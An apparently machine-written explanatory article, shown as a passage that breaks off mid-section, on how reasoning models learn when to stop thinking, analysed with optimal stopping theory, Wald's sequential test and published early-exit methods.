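# When Reasoning Models Stop Thinking: Learned Stopping Decisions and Optimal Stopping Theory

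## How reasoning models end their thinking, and what optimal stopping theory is

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a chain of thought before it gives its final answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used example, and most leading models now work this way. A chain of thought can be a few dozen words long or tens of thousands, and where it ends depends mostly on the model's own output. Thinking longer takes more time and money, and it may catch a mistake or change nothing.

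Optimal stopping theory is the branch of probability that studies how someone watching an uncertain process should choose when to act. Mathematicians developed it for gambling, weapons testing and finance long before language models existed. It defines exactly what it means for a model to stop too early or go on too long.

### The closing token

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often holds a hundred thousand or more. A sampling program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In a reasoning model, a special closing token ends the thinking section and starts the answer. This token has some probability at every position, usually a tiny one. In the basic design, which has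 no separate timer, the thinking ends the first time the sampler picks the closing token.

Suppose that this probability were 1 in 2,000 at every token. Thinking would then last 2,000 tokens on average, and training that raised the probability to 1 in 1,000 would halve the average without changing anything else about the model. In real models, the probability varies with the prefix, the part of the chain of thought written so far. Training can therefore, in principle, make the closing token likely after a checked result and unlikely after an unresolved contradiction, instead of shortening or lengthening all thinking uniformly.

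Much of the relevant training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A developer collects questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model generates a complete response, including its chain of thought. In the basic form of RLVR, the program assigns a reward based only on the final answer, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses like the rewarded ones more probable. If responses that include a second check receive higher rewards on average than responses that end before it, training lowers the probability of the closing token at the earlier point.

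A common algorithm for the adjustment is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model generates a group of responses, say eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and, in the original version, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO then raises the probability of the tokens in the right responses and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones, while limiting how much one update can gain from large changes in these probabilities. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Every token in a response, including the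 closing token, gets the response's score, and the way the algorithm averages over tokens affects how long responses grow.

### Stopping problems and how to solve them

Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines a stopping problem by a sequence of random observations whose joint probabilities the decision maker knows, and a reward for stopping after each possible history of observations. The reward accounts for any costs of continuing. For example, if someone selling a house receives one offer a day and pays living costs of $c$ a day, accepting an offer of $x$ on day $n$ brings in $x - nc$. A stopping rule specifies whether to stop or continue after each history. The day on which it stops is random and is called the stopping time. The decision to stop on day $n$ may depend only on the first $n$ observations.

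The textbook's definition also allows a rule to give a probability of stopping at each stage instead of a yes or no. A reasoning model's closing-token probability is therefore a randomized stopping rule, with the prefix as the history. Randomizing brings no gain in theory, since some rule without it always does as well. The decision maker also doesn't have to know the reward when stopping, just as a student who hands in an exam doesn't yet know the mark. In such cases, replacing the reward with its expected value, given everything observed so far, doesn't change the best rule.

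That expected reward from stopping now is the stopping value. Against it stands the continuation value: the expected reward from going on and stopping at the best later moment, after paying for the extra observations. The best rule compares the two. Write $R(s)$ for the stopping value in situation $s$, $c$ for the cost of one more observation, and $s'$ for the situation after it. The value $V(s)$ of being in situation $s$ and choosing well from there on then satisfies

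$$V(s) = \max\{\,R(s),\; -c + \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s]\,\}.$$

This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. $V$ appears on both sides because the value of continuing depends on how well one will stop later. QuantEcon's *Optimal Stopping*, a textbook chapter for economists, covers problems with finitely many situations and discounted future rewards. It proves that for these problems an equation of this kind has exactly one solution, and that stopping is optimal whenever the stopping value is at least as large as the continuation value.

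Backward induction solves the equation when there is a last possible stage. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Hill (2009) works through a game in which the player can roll a fair die up to five times, can stop after any roll, and wins as many gold coins as the last roll shows.

We can find the best strategy by working backward from the last roll. A player with one roll left can expect 3.5 coins. With two rolls left, the player should stop on a 4, 5 or 6 and otherwise roll again, which is worth 4.25 coins on average. With three rolls left, the player should stop only on a 5 or 6, because a 4 is less than the 4.25 expected from continuing. The same rule holds with four and five rolls left, and the full game is worth a little over 5.1 coins on average. A charge for rolling makes the player less choosy. If each further roll cost one coin, a player with one roll left would expect only 2.5 coins from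 it and should stop on a 3 or higher.

Backward induction needs a value for every history that might arise, and the number of histories grows quickly with the number of observations. Ferguson's chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* notes that twenty observations with ten possible values each are already too many for a computer. A common shortcut is the one-step look-ahead rule, also called the myopic rule, which compares stopping now with taking exactly one more observation and then stopping. If taking one more observation is better, continuing is optimal, because at least one plan for continuing beats stopping now. But the rule can stop too early. If the rewards for stopping at successive stages are 1, 0 and 2, it stops at the first stage with 1, although waiting until the third would give 2.

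Ferguson calls a problem monotone if, once the one-step rule favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later stage whatever happens. If a monotone problem has a last stage, the one-step rule is optimal. The house sale is monotone if the seller may go back to earlier offers. The best offer so far never falls, so the expected gain from one more offer never rises, and once that gain is below a day's living costs it stays below. For offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, another of Ferguson's chapters, *Applications. Markov Models*, finds that the seller should accept the first offer of at least $1 - \sqrt{2c}$, where $c$ is the daily cost and is no more than one half. The seller should therefore hold out for at least 0.8 if the daily cost is 0.02, but only 0.6 if it is 0.08.

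Outside monotone problems, the one-step rule ignores what *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) calls option value, which is the value of the later choices that a step makes possible. The paper is about tuning machine-learning systems by pausing and resuming training runs, but the same analysis applies here. The advantage of continuing is the expected gain from the next step, minus its cost, plus the option value. Stopping under the one-step rule is therefore premature exactly when the option value exceeds the cost minus the expected immediate gain. Lower step costs make this error more likely. The paper shows that, in situations where the rule stops at both of two costs, a stop that is premature at the higher cost is also premature at the lower one.

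### Wald's sequential test

The modern theory of optimal stopping grew out of a wartime complaint, which Coleman retells from Friedman's memoirs in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. The US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and the standard statistical method fixed the number of firings in advance, at perhaps 1,000. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer would often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was plainly better. Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not turn this into a method, so they took the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald's answer was the sequential probability ratio test, which he published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

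For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.7 or 0.3, and someone has to say which. They consider the two equally likely at first. A head is 7/3 times as probable if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, so by Bayes' rule each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 7/3, and each tail multiplies them by 3/7. A head and a tail cancel, so the odds depend only on the lead, which is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Twelve heads and eight tails give the same odds as four heads in a row.

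Being 95% sure requires odds of at least 19 to 1, which takes a lead of four. A lead of three gives odds of only $(7/3)^3 \approx 12.7$, while a lead of four gives about 29.6, or a probability of 96.7%. Being 99% sure requires odds of at least 99 to 1, which takes a lead of six, since five gives about 69 and six gives about 161, or 99.4%. Wald's test is to keep tossing until the lead reaches the required size and then name the side that is ahead.

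How large should the required lead be? That depends on the error cost, meaning how much worse a wrong verdict is than a right one, compared with the price of a toss. Coleman writes the choice as a Bellman equation over the current probability $p$ that the first hypothesis is true:

$$J(p) = \min\{(1-p)L_0,\; pL_1,\; c + \mathbb{E}[J(p')]\}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected total loss. The first two terms are the expected losses from accepting one hypothesis or the other, and the third is the cost of another observation plus the expected loss afterwards. The solution always has the same shape, with one boundary near certainty on each side and a region between them in which it pays to go on. The boundaries do not shift as the test proceeds, because the money already spent is gone whatever happens next. For the coin, with both mistakes equally costly, the equation gives these answers:

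| Required lead | Chance of a right verdict | Average number of tosses | Best when a mistake costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.0 | 5 to 17 tosses |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 17 to 36 tosses |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 36 to 73 tosses |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 73 to 152 tosses |
| 5 | 98.6% | 12.1 | 152 to 330 tosses |
| 6 | 99.4% | 14.8 | 330 to 739 tosses |

If avoiding a mistake is worth fewer than five tosses, the tester should guess without tossing. If it is worth 100 tosses, the tester should wait for a lead of four, and if it is worth 500, for a lead of six. This fivefold increase lengthens the average test from 9.3 tosses to 14.8. The number of tosses grows much more slowly than the stakes because, beyond a lead of two, each extra step in the required lead cuts the chance of error by more than half and adds no more than three tosses to the average test. When one kind of mistake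 is worse than the other, the tester should require a larger lead before giving the verdict that risks the worse mistake.

The one-step rule can fail badly with the same coin. After one head, "heads" has a probability of 70%. Another toss would raise that to 84.5% or lower it to 50%, and neither outcome would make "tails" the better guess. The expected accuracy after one more toss is therefore still exactly 70%, so a rule that looks only one step ahead stops after the first toss, even if the penalty for a mistake equals a million tosses. Looking two steps ahead is enough to show a benefit from continuing, because two tails in a row would make "tails" the better guess. When the penalty for a mistake equals 100 tosses, the average total loss from tosses and mistakes is equivalent to 31 tosses for the one-step rule and 12.6 for Wald's test.

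Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Stopping at a four-toss lead gives 96.7% accuracy after an average of 9.3 tosses, while a test with a fixed number of tosses needs 19 to match that accuracy. About a quarter of the sequential runs end after four tosses, and the long runs are those in which heads and tails stay close.

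In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated the general size of this saving for a signal that arrives continuously with random noise. When both kinds of error must be equally rare, the sequential test needs between 36% and 75% fewer observations on average. The saving grows with the accuracy required, from about 51% at 95% accuracy to 58% at 99%. Savings near 75% are mostly theoretical, since even a 70% saving requires an error rate of about 2 in 10 million. When the two error limits differ, the 36% minimum no longer holds, and the saving can shrink almost to nothing if the limits are very small. All of these results also assume that the tester knows exactly how much each observation should count, as with the factor of 7/3, but a reasoning model isn't given such a number for the next paragraph of its thinking.

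### The value of computation

Unlike a coin toss, thinking usually brings in no new information from outside, but it can still improve a decision. A chess player who studies a position for ten minutes sees the same board at the end, yet may choose a better move. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald argued in 1991 that the same comparison of costs and benefits applies to thinking, with steps of computation in place of observations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision from carrying it out and continuing optimally afterwards, minus the cost of all the computing involved. The agent should stop thinking and act when no available computation has a positive value. In the formal version, the situation $s$ is the agent's current state of belief, and a computation moves the agent from one belief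 state to another. Every computation has a cost, and only the final action earns a reward.

The definition is hard to apply because finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, as *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes and Russell and Wefald had already acknowledged. Later researchers therefore used myopic versions, which pick the computation with the best immediate benefit. These can outperform planners that do not weigh their computations at all, but the coin example shows their risk. Often no single step of thought can change the current answer even though several together could, and a myopic estimate then puts the value of further thinking at zero.

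Psychologists have since used the idea to study people, an approach called resource-rational analysis. They judge a mind by how well it balances the quality of its decisions against the time and effort needed to reach them. Oh and Gobet (2025) review this work in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, including a model that treats the search for a half-remembered fact as an optimal stopping problem. In this model, the feeling of knowing the answer is evidence that the search will succeed, so people keep trying when the feeling is strong and give up sooner when it is weak.

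Oh and Gobet also describe Rational Metareasoning, a 2024 method by De Sabbata and colleagues for training language models. Its reward for a chain of thought is the increase in the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, minus a fixed penalty per token. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, a chain that raises this probability from 20% to 80% earns a positive reward if it has fewer than about 1,390 tokens, while one that raises it from 90% to 95% must have fewer than about 54. Models trained on this reward wrote shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. The method scores the whole chain after the model has finished it. *OS-Pruner* (2026), a method for shortening chains of thought, instead makes the stopping comparison partway through, weighing the estimated correctness of the answer so far against a penalty for each token.

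## The stopping problem inside a chain of thought

*OS-Pruner* treats each paragraph of a chain of thought as one step in a stopping problem. The situation $s$ is the question together with the prefix. At the end of every paragraph there are two possible actions: write another paragraph, or end the thinking and give a forced answer, which is the answer the model produces when it must reply at once. Stopping at $s$ earns the reward

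$$r(s) = A(s) - \lambda L(s),$$

where $A(s)$ is 1 if the forced answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $L(s)$ is the number of tokens written so far, and $\lambda$ is the token price, the charge for one more token. The price has the same units as the reward for a right answer. At a price of 0.00005, for instance, 1,000 tokens cost 0.05, as much as five percentage points of accuracy are worth, and 20,000 tokens cost as much as a right answer earns. The experiments in *OS-Pruner* used prices between 0 and 0.0002. Only the ratio of the price to the error cost matters, so doubling the error cost has the same effect as halving the price.

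In *OS-Pruner*, a small trained policy decides when to stop, and the reasoning model stays frozen. The problem is the same for a reasoning model that ends its own thinking, except that it can emit the closing token at any point instead of stopping only between paragraphs.

### What a stopping rule can know

A developer can compute $A(s)$ during training, because a program compares each forced answer with the answer key. On a new question there is no key. The most that a stopping rule can use is $p(s)$, the probability that the forced answer is right given the question and the prefix. A prefix has $p = 0.6$ if 60% of the cases that look the same to the rule lead to a right forced answer. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, write the expected reward in this form, as a probability given the observed prefix minus the token price times the expected number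 of tokens. With $p$ as the stopping value, the Bellman equation for a chain of thought is

$$V(s) = \max\{\,p(s),\; \mathbb{E}[V(s') - \lambda \ell \mid s]\,\}.$$

Here $s'$ is the situation after the next paragraph and $\ell$ is the number of tokens in that paragraph. The second term is the continuation value. The tokens already written don't affect the comparison, because they count equally against stopping and continuing.

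Replacing $p$ with the true 0 or 1 would change the problem. Suppose that a forced answer is 60% likely to be right, and that 1,000 more tokens, at a penalty of 0.05, would correct three quarters of the wrong answers and spoil none of the right ones. Accuracy would rise to 90%, so continuing is worth $0.90 - 0.05 = 0.85$. Someone with the answer key and the finished trace would stop at once in the 60% of cases that were already right, continue only in the 30% where the tokens help, and give up at once on the remaining 10%, earning $0.60 + 0.30 \times 0.95 = 0.885$. Training cannot close the gap between this hindsight optimum and the achievable optimum of 0.85, which is the best result possible for a rule that sees only the prefix.

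### Why confidence cannot decide alone

Now take a second prefix whose current answer is also 60% likely to be right, but where the same 1,000 tokens would raise the probability only to 62%. Continuing is worth $0.62 - 0.05 = 0.57$, less than the 0.60 from stopping. The best rule therefore continues from the first prefix and stops at the second, even though confidence in the current answer is the same. The first prefix might end just before a calculation that will test the result. In the second, the arithmetic might be finished and the remaining doubt due to an ambiguous word in the question, which more arithmetic won't resolve.

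Many early-stopping methods end the thinking once the estimated probability of a correct answer passes a fixed threshold. Such a rule must treat these two prefixes alike. Theorem 1 of *OS-Pruner* shows that for any token price between 0 and 1 and any factor $K$, there is a stopping problem in which the optimal rule earns more than $K$ times as much as the best fixed threshold, even if the threshold rule knows $p$ exactly.

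The proof needs only two prefixes, equally common and equally long. At both, the forced answer has the same small probability $\varepsilon$ of being right. From the good prefix, one more token leads to an answer that is certainly right. From the bad prefix, the model writes $M$ more tokens and arrives at an answer that is certainly wrong. The optimal rule continues from the good prefix, which earns $1-\lambda$, and stops at the bad one, which earns $\varepsilon$. A threshold rule that stops at both earns $\varepsilon$. One that continues from both earns $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda-\lambda M)$ on average, and this is no more than $\varepsilon$ once $M$ is large enough. The optimal rule therefore beats the best threshold by a factor of

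$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda)+\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1-\lambda}{2\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2},$$

which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With a token price of 0.00005 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the argument works if the bad prefix leads to about 19,600 wasted tokens, a realistic length for a long chain of thought. The optimal rule then earns about 0.505 and the best threshold 0.01. Letting the threshold vary with length wouldn't help, because the two prefixes are equally long.

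This is a worst case. The factor is so large because the threshold rule's reward is almost zero, and the absolute loss in this construction always stays below 0.5. The proof also assumes that something in the prefix distinguishes good from bad. If nothing does, no rule can beat the threshold. In *OS-Pruner*'s tests on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a threshold rule reached 76.9% accuracy and the trained policy reached 78.1%, but the threshold rule used about 70% more tokens.

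Predicting whether a chain will end with a right answer is also not enough to decide when to stop it. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) describes two chains that each have a 50% chance of ending with a right answer. If forced to answer now, the model would be right 75% of the time in the first chain and 25% of the time in the second. It would be better to stop the first and continue the second, even with no penalty for using more tokens.

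Such a forecast also does not show when further thinking will do harm. An accurate forecast already accounts for whatever the rest of the chain will do, so on average its next value equals its present one. Probability theorists call such a process a martingale. If a model is likely to drop a right answer later, the forecast is already low and does not drift downward on average as the mistake approaches.

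If $p$ is the chance that an answer forced now is right and $q$ is the chance of a right answer at the natural end of the chain, running to the end beats stopping now when $q - p$ exceeds the expected total penalty for the remaining tokens. The second of the two chains would gain 25 percentage points, so with a penalty of 0.00005 per token, running to the end is better if it is expected to take fewer than 5,000 more tokens. Even when running to the end isn't worthwhile, continuing may be, because the model can still stop before the end. Ni and colleagues therefore also estimate the chance that at least one later forced answer will be right.

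When a prefix is almost certain to be right, confidence alone can justify stopping. Further thinking can raise the probability of a correct answer by at most $1-p$, so the optimal rule uses at most $(1-p)/\lambda$ further tokens on average. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved a general version of this bound for choosing among actions by simulation. With $\lambda = 0.00005$, the bound is 8,000 tokens for a prefix that is 60% likely to be right and 200 for one that is 99% likely to be right. If the next paragraph is certain to take more than 200 tokens, the model should therefore stop at 99%, whatever else the prefix contains.

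### Gains that arrive late

Some thinking helps only after several steps. Suppose the model spends one step setting up an equation and a second solving it. Its forced answer is right with probability 0.30 now, still 0.30 after the first step, and 0.80 after the second, and each step carries a penalty of 0.05. One-step look-ahead stops now, because stopping now is worth 0.30 and stopping after the next step is worth $0.30 - 0.05 = 0.25$.

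Backward induction starts from the last step. After the first step, continuing is worth $0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75$, compared with 0.30 for stopping there. Continuing now is therefore worth $0.75 - 0.05 = 0.70$, so the one-step rule loses 0.40 by stopping now. In the terms of *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, the first step has a net gain of −0.05 and an option value of 0.45.

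The equation example isn't monotone in Ferguson's sense, because the one-step rule would continue if it got past the first step. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) studies software for controlling robots and playing games that refines each decision over up to eight internal steps. Its condition for relying on the rule is simpler than Ferguson's. Stopping at the first gain smaller than its cost is optimal if the gains never increase from one step to the next. With accuracies of 0.30, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.73 and a cost of 0.05, the gains are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.03, and the rule correctly stops at 0.70. In the equation example the gains increase from 0 to 0.50, so the condition fails.

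The look-ahead decision also depends on the size of a step. If the two steps in the equation example counted as one, look-ahead would compare 0.30 with 0.70 and continue. A single token rarely changes the forced answer, so a rule that looked only one token ahead would end most chains almost immediately. Longer steps make this less likely, but a model that can stop only at long intervals will often generate tokens it doesn't need.

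### Differences from textbook problems

A model that keeps thinking can replace a right answer with a wrong one, whereas the house seller who can return to earlier offers never loses the best offer so far. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 cases in which the reasoning model R1-32B correctly answered a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but got it wrong when given more tokens to think with. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and abandoned it.

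Those 80 cases show how right answers disappear, but they don't show how often this happens. Zhou and colleagues measured that with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They found 379 points in its chains on MATH-500 at which the forced answer was right, and ran four new continuations from each. On average, 3.6% of the continuations ended with a wrong answer. All four continuations ended with the right answer at 348 of the points, and a few problems accounted for most of the wrong answers.

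A stopping rule has to weigh these losses against the wrong answers that further thinking would correct. If a prefix's answer is 90% likely to be right, losing right answers at a rate of 3.6% would lower accuracy by about 3.2 points. Further thinking would have to correct about a third of the wrong answers to break even, before any penalty for token use. Even an ideal reasoner would lose some right answers, because evidence sometimes misleads. But it would switch only when the evidence favoured the new answer, so thinking longer would never lower its expected accuracy. Language models have no such guarantee, so the best rule may have to stop them even when there is no penalty for token use.

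Falling accuracy curves can make this seem more common than it is. Researchers often plot the accuracy of forced answers among the chains still running at each length, and the curve tends to drop at long lengths. Much of the drop can come from changes in which chains are still running. Suppose four chains are running and three have right answers. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining chains falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

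Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy among chains still running fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept going improved by 20.0 points over that stretch, but the chains that stopped were mostly right, and losing them lowered accuracy by 24.4 points. The estimated effect on continuing chains was positive in all 11 combinations of model and setting, though in the one with the longest token limit it was too uncertain to rule out a decline. In these models, none of which had more than 8 billion parameters, more thinking lowers accuracy on some questions but raises it on average.

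Forced answers also change briefly and then change back. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found about three such reversals per chain on multiple-choice and numerical questions. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how misleading a forced answer can be at such a moment. At 90 points where the model had a right answer, they inserted a sentence that falsely announced an error and gave a wrong answer. Immediately afterwards, only 32.2% of forced answers were right, yet 93.6% of continued chains still ended with the right answer, almost as many as without the insertion. The insertion had greatly reduced the value of stopping at that point while hardly changing the value of continuing.

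Unlike the tester in Wald's test, the model also writes its own evidence. The tester's beliefs don't affect how the coin lands, but each paragraph in a chain of thought depends on the ones before it. If the model misreads the question at the start, a later check may repeat the misreading, so two calculations that agree may be little stronger evidence than one. Tools can bring in outside evidence, but then steps vary in the resources they use as well as in their usefulness. *STARE* (2026), a method for agents that answer questions about long videos, applies a Bellman equation to this case. Two situations with similar support for the current answer can have different continuation values because the next piece of evidence takes more resources to fetch in one, or because different evidence is available.

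The continuation value also depends on the model that continues the reasoning. If training makes a model better at finding its own mistakes, continuing from the same prefix becomes more valuable, and a rule that was optimal before may now stop too early. Freezing the reasoning model, as *OS-Pruner* does, keeps the optimal stopping rule fixed. Reinforcement learning on whole responses changes both the reasoning and when the model emits the closing token, so the optimal rule shifts during training.

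### What the optimality results assume

Backward induction is infeasible for a chain of thought because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ sequences of just 1,000 tokens. Proofs of optimality therefore rely on simplified models of thinking.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, treats a chain of thought as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A wrong final answer costs 1 and each step costs $\lambda$, which here is a price per step instead of per token. The stopping rule tracks entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the possible answers. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability. The rule stops the first time entropy falls to

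$$h^* = \frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The spectral gap $\gamma$ measures how quickly the effect of the process's starting state fades. In this model, a larger gap makes uncertainty shrink faster. With $\lambda = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, the threshold is about 0.31. If only two answers were possible, the rule would stop when one had a probability of about 91%. According to the theorem, the rule's expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most an amount proportional to the chance of an error in a single step.

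This result is compatible with Theorem 1 of *OS-Pruner*, even though an entropy threshold is a kind of confidence threshold, because Guo's model applies the same $\gamma$ to every prefix. Uncertainty must then shrink at a guaranteed average rate, so the hopeless prefix in *OS-Pruner*'s proof cannot occur there.

The guarantee also applies only after a burn-in period, during which the influence of the process's starting point fades. For the language model Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Guo estimates a burn-in of about 55 steps, while the average chain has 12.4. The guarantee therefore covers only about 4% of GSM8K chains, about 2% of chains on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and fewer than 1% on the MATH competition problems. A weaker result applies to shorter chains but adds $\lambda$ times the burn-in to the bound on the loss. At $\lambda = 0.025$ this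 adds about 1.4, more than the whole penalty for a wrong answer, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

The rule did much better in practice than these guarantees require. Across the three benchmarks, it achieved on average 81% of an oracle's reduction in loss. The tests used Llama-3.1 models prompted to reason step by step, whose chains are far shorter than those of most reasoning models. Because the program cannot observe entropy over final answers, the practical version used a smoothed entropy of the model's next-token predictions instead.

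Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning*, summarize the current point in a chain with four numbers computed from the model's internal activations and predictions. They measure how spread out the activations are within the latest sentence, how far they have moved since the previous one, whether they keep moving in the same direction, and how uncertain the next-token predictions are. If the stopping value and the continuation value depend only on these numbers, the optimal rule stops exactly where the continuation value is no larger than the stopping value. A corollary is that a rule with a fixed depth or schedule is suboptimal whenever continuing is better in some of the states the model reaches and stopping is better in others.

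The first result restates the Bellman comparison, so its practical use depends on whether four numbers are enough to decide when to stop. When Gong and colleagues set one number at a time to its average, the earlier sentence that their system ranked as most useful changed in 26.5% to 56.2% of cases. The system evidently uses the numbers, but they could still omit something that matters for stopping. Its stopping component also learned from rough signs that a chain was ready to end, rather than from estimates of the two values in the theorem. The corollary requires much less, because any summary of the prefix can improve on a fixed schedule if it separates some worthwhile continuations from some worthless ones.

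A theorem by Salla and Stepputtis can be used to calculate how much accuracy a fixed schedule can lose. Suppose one question in ten is hard, accuracy on hard questions rises evenly from 0 to 100% over ten steps, and the other questions need only one step. With a rule that recognizes hard questions without error, the model answers every question correctly in 1.9 steps on average. With any schedule that ignores the question and uses the same average number of steps, the model gets at least 81% of the hard questions wrong, even if the schedule's lengths are random.

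## Estimating partway whether more thinking will help

On a new question, a stopping rule has to estimate the stopping and continuation values from the prefix alone. The estimate must also take little compute, because a token spent checking progress uses as much compute as a token spent thinking. Most published methods estimate only how good the current answer is. Others detect when the thinking has stalled, and one, Re-FORC, forecasts how much the answer would improve with more tokens.

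### Evidence about the current answer

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, use the model's confidence in a trial answer to decide when to end its thinking. Their program makes the model write a trial answer at points where a chain of thought tends to change direction, often at the word "Wait". If the model's confidence is high, the thinking ends. Otherwise the program discards the trial answer and the model continues thinking.

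Confidence here means the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.95, the confidence is about 0.95, although the chance of generating all three is about 0.85. Neither number is the probability that the answer is right, since a model can be almost certain to write a wrong answer.

The trial answers add few tokens. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) compared several stopping methods on the same chains and counted the tokens used for trial answers. These added less than 2% to the thinking tokens for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and about 7% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

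Studies conflict on how well the method works. Yang and colleagues tested it with 11 models on 10 benchmarks and found that it shortened chains by 19.1% to 80.1% on average and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%. Hosseini and colleagues found that it shortened the thinking of four models by 19% to 45% but lowered their accuracy by 1.0 to 3.7 points. *Stop When Enough* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much more erratic results from its own reproduction. On MATH-500, the method cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 91.4% to 51.2% but raised that of gpt-oss-20B from 80.8% to 83.2%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, gpt-oss-20B scored 15.7% with early stopping. Random guessing would score 25% on average, so some of the losses probably come from answers in the wrong format rather than from stopping too soon.

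Even with a faultless implementation, the same level of confidence can mean different things at different points in a chain. Hosseini and colleagues found that confidence tends to rise during a chain even when the final answer is wrong, so early confidence separates right chains from wrong ones better than late confidence does. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *Confidence Leaps in LLM Reasoning*, found that confidence often jumps suddenly instead of building gradually, so a model with low confidence may be one paragraph away from a jump.

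Writing out a whole trial answer may be unnecessary. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) inserts the closing token after each paragraph and computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 95-to-5 split gives 0.20. For some older models, the entropy is informative only if the program also inserts "The final answer:".

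The rule waits for this entropy $H$ to become steady, whatever its level. After each paragraph it updates a running mean $M$ and a running variance $V$:

$$M \leftarrow 0.8M + 0.2H, \qquad V \leftarrow 0.8V + 0.2(H - M)^2.$$

The model stops thinking once $V$ falls below a threshold, but never within the first 20 paragraphs. Each check takes about as much computation as one extra token, while even a single trial answer took more than 50 times as long. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can also run the checks for one with 70 billion, because it only has to read the larger model's text. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the rule saved 13% to 21% of the tokens without lowering accuracy.

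A steady entropy shows that recent paragraphs changed little, but later ones may still change a lot. In the earlier equation example, accuracy stays flat during the first step and jumps during the second. The entropy of a single token can also miss uncertainty about the full answer. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, 17 and 19 begin with the same token, so that token's entropy can be near zero while the model is undecided between them.

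The opposite failure occurs on questions the model can't solve. The entropy often never becomes steady, and the chain runs to its token limit. For GPQA, Wang and colleagues therefore report results only for questions the model eventually answered with over 80% accuracy. Someone using the model couldn't identify those questions in advance.

Another sign of readiness is that the answer has stopped changing. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning and recorded when each chain's answer settled. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, most often settled near the start. Answers settled about 80% of the way through on GSM8K and MATH-500, and about 90% on GPQA and AIME.

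Later reasoning can change an answer, so whether it has settled can be known only once the chain is complete. Liu and Wang's practical rule instead stops when a fixed number of successive forced answers agree. On Natural Questions, this raised accuracy from 35.0% to 38.4% with 37% fewer tokens. On AIME, where answers usually settle near the end, it removed 82% of the tokens and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 13.3%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 55.0%.

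The rule fails on hard problems because successive forced answers aren't independent evidence. A sentence such as "Let me define the variables" gives the model no reason to change its guess, so five identical answers may be one guess repeated. Frequent checking also uses a lot of compute. When Hosseini and colleagues ran this rule on Qwen3-4B, the forced answers added 1,140 tokens to 2,051 tokens of thinking.

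### Signs that the thinking has stalled

A rule that waits for high confidence can shorten successful chains, but it leaves failing ones running. On AIME, Hosseini and colleagues found that correct chains averaged 12,000 tokens and incorrect ones more than 25,000. About three in ten of Qwen3-4B's chains were incorrect, and they used nearly half of its tokens. Stopping these chains earlier would save many tokens and could lose few correct answers, if the rule can tell which chains are failing.

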